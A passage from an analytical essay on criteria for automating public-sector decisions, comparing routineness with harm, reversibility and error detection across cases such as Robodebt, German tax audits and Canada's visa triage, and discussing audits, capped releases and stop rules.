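The formula assumes that each case has a right answer, so it doesn't account for legal discretion. To check for discretion, an office can give the same 20 files to several experienced officials and have a lawyer examine the disagreements. If the lawyer finds that two different outcomes for the same file were both lawful, the decision involves discretion, and the office needs both a good audit and legal authority to automate it.

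When the system fails, how long people suffer depends on how well staff can take over. An organization can test this directly by switching the system off for a day, counting the cases staff can decide, and checking what happens to the people whose cases are left undecided.

### Two other lists of criteria

Ghanem uses five properties: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. All but time-criticality match the criteria of severity, reversibility, an independent check and exposure to manipulation. Time-criticality compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. Ghanem treats staff competence as a condition for human review and has no separate criterion for whether errors are discovered.

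The five properties set the highest level of autonomy an action may have. A system may act entirely alone only if its actions can be undone quickly and automatically, do little harm, are easy to verify independently and are hard to manipulate. If one of these conditions fails, the system may still act within limits set in advance by a named person, with a veto and a random audit. When an error would do serious harm or be hard to undo, and there is time for review, a person has to approve each action.

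Under this rule, a person would approve each decision to stop a benefit. The notices could go out with only an audit, as long as someone can verify the addresses independently and nobody can tamper with them. They would not qualify for full autonomy because nobody can recall a letter once it has been sent.

Ghanem's rule also allows AI to do some work that is far from routine unsupervised. In the final of a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems searched real software for security flaws with no human help. Of 63 planted flaws, they found 54 and produced accepted fixes for 68%. They also found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. Ghanem would let a system hunt for flaws unsupervised in an isolated copy of the software, where its mistakes can't affect anyone. Installing a fix on a live system needs more protection, such as automatic tests, release to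 a small group of users first and a way to roll the change back.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven properties of tasks that matter when handing them to an AI agent, including criticality, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity. Routineness isn't among them, though the paper accepts looser oversight for tasks that are "less consequential and more routine". The paper classes sending an external email as irreversible, so using reversibility as the only criterion would hold back a lot of harmless office work. An office also has to consider how severe the harm from a mistake could be.

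### Routineness and the criteria side by side

The table applies both approaches to systems from earlier sections. It leaves out several criteria to keep the comparison readable.

| System | Routine? | Harm to the person worst placed | Time to correct an error | Do errors come to light? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address reading | Mostly, but handwriting defied written rules | A late letter | Days | Usually, to postal staff or the recipient | Decades of use |
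| Spam filters | Frequent, but always changing | A missed message | Seconds, once seen | Usually, to the user | Decades of use |
| Trelleborg's social assistance | Yes | No money for food | Unknown | Refusals do, to the applicant | Much faster decisions, error rate unknown |
| Child Benefit suspensions | Yes | Lost income | Weeks to months | Yes, but the claimant had to prove it | 61% of people in closed enquiries were eligible |
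| Michigan's fraud findings | Yes | Seized wages and a fourfold penalty | Up to years | Often only when money disappeared | 70% of reviewed findings reversed |
| Robodebt | Yes | A debt for income from years before | Years | Hard to prove without old payslips | All debts based on averaging cancelled |
| Australian payment cancellations | Yes | Lost income | Months to years | No, because checkers used the old rule | 985 unlawful cancellations |
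| Cigna's PxDx | Yes | An unexpected bill | Seven months in one case | Only if the patient appealed | Error rate unknown |
| Meta's account bans | Partly | A lost business | Hours to never | Yes, but some appeals went nowhere | Error rate unknown |

A manager who asked only whether a task was routine would have approved most of the systems that failed and might have hesitated over spam filtering. The columns on harm and correction separate the failures from the two long-running successes much better than routineness does. They also flag Trelleborg, where the sources report no mass failure. That may be a false alarm, or nobody may have looked for a failure there.

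### Why the table is weak evidence

The failures are in the table because journalists, courts and auditors investigate systems that hurt people. Failures that cause severe harm are also more likely to become known, so severity would appear to predict failure in the table even if systems that risk severe harm and those that risk mild harm failed equally often.

Hindsight helps any list of criteria, especially a long one. Suppose each of nine criteria would raise a warning about 30% of all systems, purely at random. The chance that at least one of them warns about a given system is

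1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%

After a system fails, people can nearly always find a criterion that "predicted" the failure. In a fair test, people would score a random sample of systems on the criteria before knowing how they turned out, and auditors would then measure the harm. No such study seems to exist, although governments that publish registers of their systems have made one possible.

The US audit of unemployment denials avoids part of this problem because it covers every state, whether or not the state has had a scandal. O'Rourke, who writes for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, reports that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the past ten years. Of the audit's three types of denial, "monetary" denials are the closest to arithmetic, since the agency decides whether the worker had enough wages or hours in a set period. The other two involve judgments such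 as why someone left a job or whether they are looking for a new one.

All three types of denial have mostly had improper denial rates of 10% to 15% since 2011, and the rate for monetary denials was 11% in 2023. This gives little support to routineness as a guide to accuracy. If it were a good guide, monetary denials should be much more accurate than the other two types. Hard cases account for a large share of the errors. In some monetary denials, the agency had recalculated the result but hadn't considered wages from the alternative period that many states allow. These were only 7% of monetary denials but 36% of the improper ones. The figures come from random samples, but they cover decisions by staff as well as computers, so they don't measure AI's accuracy. They also can't test the other criteria.

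### A trial without effect and a capped release

If the criteria don't rule a task out, the office still has to find out how the system behaves. The safest way to start is a trial in which the system and staff decide the same real cases, but staff don't see the system's answers and only their decisions take effect. Someone then investigates every disagreement and checks a random sample of the agreements, because staff and the system can rely on the same wrong record.

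A trial like this can't show how people outside the office will respond to the system, because they aren't dealing with it yet. The next stage is a real release with a cap on the number of decisions, set low enough that staff could correct them all if every one were wrong. For example, if staff can correct 300 wrong refusals a week, the system should start with no more than 300 refusals a week.

The office also has to keep the system at each stage long enough for errors to appear. Suppose the system starts with 100 decisions a week and the number doubles every week, while a typical error takes eight weeks to appear. By the end of the eighth week, the system has made 25,500 decisions, and the office is only beginning to learn of errors in the first 100. Robodebt's jump from a small trial to mass mailing left no time to learn from the first complaints.

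### Random audits that are real checks

German tax offices have a legal duty to carry out random audits. Their software checks each return for risks, and if it finds none, the office can issue the tax assessment without any official having read the return. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, which appears in English in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*, sets four minimum conditions for such systems:

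- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
- Officials must review the cases that the system picks out.
- Officials must be able to choose further cases themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system is doing its job.

The law doesn't guarantee that officials check the randomly selected returns properly. The audit court of Rhineland-Palatinate examined 488 randomly selected assessments from the state's tax offices and found faulty or inadequate work in 293 of them, or 60% (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). Officials had tried to establish the facts in only one case in five, and had checked these files no more deeply than files in which the software had flagged a single item for review.

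The faults had reduced tax revenue by a net sum of more than €175,000. They had also made the cases less reliable as evidence for the national working groups, which used them to decide how to improve the software. The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it introduced new training. It had also cut the random share from 3% to 2%, the level in other states. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, even 2% is about 26,000 cases, so the state's problem was the quality of the checks rather than their number.

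The audit court proposed rules that would suit most offices. Officials should check the whole case, however small the amounts, and ask for the necessary documents. They should not accept a claim just because it is "credible and plausible", and should record their reasoning so others can follow it.

Bavaria had similar trouble. According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a report by the state's audit court (ORH), the finance ministry rejected special quality teams for the random cases because no evidence from other states showed that they helped. The court pointed out that there was hardly any evidence because only one state had such teams. The ministry later covered the subject at a conference and in training courses, and the court largely accepted this response.

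The US unemployment audit is closer to a full check. According to the US Department of Labor, state agencies draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them. O'Rourke reports that for denials, the auditors conduct new interviews, collect new data, and cover at least 150 cases of each type of denial per state each year. Separate samples matter when one kind of decision is rare. If 2% of an office's decisions are refusals, a random sample of 400 decisions will contain only about eight refusals.

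The right sample size depends on the stakes. If 150 cases show an error rate of 11%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. That is precise enough to spot a badly run state, but 150 cases are far too few for the benefit task in the example. Even if all 150 were correct, the true error rate could be close to 2%, which would mean $640,000 of harm at 10,000 cases a week.

### When to stop, and how to withdraw

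An office should write its rule for stopping the system before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. The rule should state what triggers a stop, name the person who must act on it, and say what happens to unfinished cases. For the benefit checks, the safe choice is to keep paying everyone until staff can review the files.

The office can pause the system when the weekly audit finds a set number of errors, but some errors are serious enough that a single one justifies a pause. If the system stops a payment even though the file contains proof of eligibility, the office should suspend that kind of decision until it knows why. It should also test that the pause works, because a pause in Australia's compliance system did not take full effect.

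Recent errors may deserve more attention than a weekly total gives them. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) compared ways of predicting AI agents' mistakes, using records of coding sessions and of multi-step tasks. In both datasets, a model that took recent incidents into account predicted later ones better than one that did not. It therefore makes sense to check an agent's next few steps as soon as it makes a mistake. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers tested their rule for handing control back and forth only in simulations. They also assumed that a supervisor sees each mistake promptly, and they warn that mistakes can accumulate when detection is slow, as it often is in benefits work.

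Too many false alarms can also make a stop rule useless, because staff learn to ignore it. In a simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, a common way of setting the alarm triggered warnings for about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk tier. The method compared samples of different sizes, and matching the sizes removed the problem. Their scheme also responds in two stages, so one unusual reading doesn't lead directly to an irreversible step.

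Appeals help correct errors sooner only if they reach a person who can change the result. An office can also continue a payment until it decides the appeal. The public then pays some people who no longer qualify, which gives the office a good reason to decide quickly. After each successful appeal, the office should also look for other people with the same problem. Australia's tribunal rulings on averaging never led to such a search.

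Finally, the office has to be willing to take work back from the system. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that combine people and AI, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. It recommends a register of every delegated task that records the level of autonomy, the reason for it and past error data, so that reducing autonomy is an ordinary decision rather than an admission of failure. An office could also let each permission expire after a year unless a new audit supports it, so that a manager has to justify continuing.

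### Automatic approval with human refusal

Many offices could avoid the worst errors by letting a system approve clear cases and leaving every refusal to a person. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, began doing something like this in 2018 for visitor visa applicants from China and India, and extended it to all countries in 2022. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* states that none of the department's AI tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

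*Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes software that identifies routine applications, such as those from certain people approved to visit Canada in the past ten years. The software can decide that such an applicant is eligible, but an officer then checks whether anything else bars the applicant, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software gives some applicants final approval with no officer involved: the electronic travel authorisation and a temporary scheme for people leaving Ukraine.

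This is one of the best uses of routineness as a signal, because the system uses it only to approve applications. An applicant who looks unusual misses the quick approval, but a person still decides the case.

Wrong approvals can be expensive, however. Suppose a system approves 9,000 benefit claims a week and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If each of the 45 wrong approvals costs the public $400 a week until a review 26 weeks later, one week's errors cost $468,000. A loss spread over all taxpayers hurts less than the same loss to a few families, but the recipients may have to repay some of the money. Someone who misunderstood the form could be told to repay $10,400.

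Approvals can also endanger other people. A wrong refusal of a gun licence is usually a nuisance, but a wrong approval could get someone killed. An office has to ask who would be harmed by each kind of error before choosing which kind of decision a person must review.

Wrong approvals are also harder to discover, because people rarely appeal a decision in their favor. The office has to look for them by sending some approved cases for a full human check. IRCC says it routinely checks whether the results of a similar tool, for visitors who want to extend their stay, are consistent with those of applications that received a full human review.

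Human refusals need checking as well. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the government's assessment of the visa system. According to that assessment, officers don't see the rules or the system's analysis, which should help them form their own view. But an officer deciding whether someone is eligible can guess that the system didn't approve that person automatically. An office could weaken this hint by also sending officers a random share of the cases the system would have approved. These cases would also serve as the audit of approvals.

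Immigration lawyers doubt that the human review is thorough. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application, and argues that they look for reasons to refuse files marked high-risk. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them. IRCC replies that its tools don't make or alter decisions, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. No independent review has tested whether the sorting leads to unequal results.

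People the system doesn't approve may also wait longer. The government rated the visa system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on rights as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only positive decisions. Das and colleagues compared these ratings with posts on Reddit, where one applicant wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child and another had a job offer that wouldn't stay open. The posts can't establish how common such harm is or whether the software caused it, but they show why an office should measure waiting times separately for people the system doesn't approve.

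### Cost, gaming and delay

Assessing a task on nine criteria takes much longer than asking whether it is routine. An office can save time by first asking how badly an error could hurt someone, how quickly anyone could undo it, and who would notice. If the answers raise as little concern as they do for misdirected notices, the office can skip the remaining criteria.

The amount of auditing can also be matched to the harm that errors cause. Checking 400 cases a week for half an hour each takes 200 hours, or $10,000 at $50 an hour. For the benefit task, this is worth the money if it leads the office to prevent at least a sixteenth of the $160,000 in harm. For the notices, the same audit would cost a hundred times as much as the errors, so checking a handful each month is enough. Ghanem argues that when volume is high, having a human approve every action can catch fewer errors than randomly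 auditing a system that runs within well-chosen limits. Where that is true, the criteria may save money.

The objection about gaming is stronger, and Canada's scoring system illustrates it. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They score their own systems and must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that doesn't know whether a decision is reversible can therefore get a lower risk score than one that knows it is irreversible.

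Adding up the points can also understate severe harm. The questions about impact on people are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system with the worst possible impact and no points for anything else would count as having only "moderate impact", a level at which the 2023 directive lets software decide alone. Real systems would nearly always score some points elsewhere, but severe harm should be enough by itself to rule out running unsupervised.

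An office can make the assessment harder to game by treating "unknown" as the worst answer and using measurements where it can. "Eleven days to restore a payment in our last test" is harder to fudge than "moderately reversible". Someone who doesn't benefit from the automation should sign the assessment, and the office should publish it where possible. Routineness is at least as easy to game, since a manager can split almost any decision into small steps and call each one routine.

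Delay harms claimants, so the calculation should include it along with the errors. If human review would hold up 9,500 eligible new claims for one extra week, and a week without the benefit does $400 of harm to a family, the delay does $3.8 million of harm, more than 20 times the harm from a week of wrongly stopped payments. The office should let the system approve such claims at once or make provisional payments, with an audit afterwards. Ghanem recommends a similar approach for urgent security decisions, in which a person sets the limits in advance and the machine acts within them.

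When the office is considering stopping a benefit, the same reasoning supports waiting. The family keeps its income during the review, and the public risks paying an extra week's benefit to someone who no longer qualifies. Starting and stopping a benefit can involve the same form, records and rules, but a week's delay does most of its harm when a benefit is being started and prevents harm when one is being stopped.
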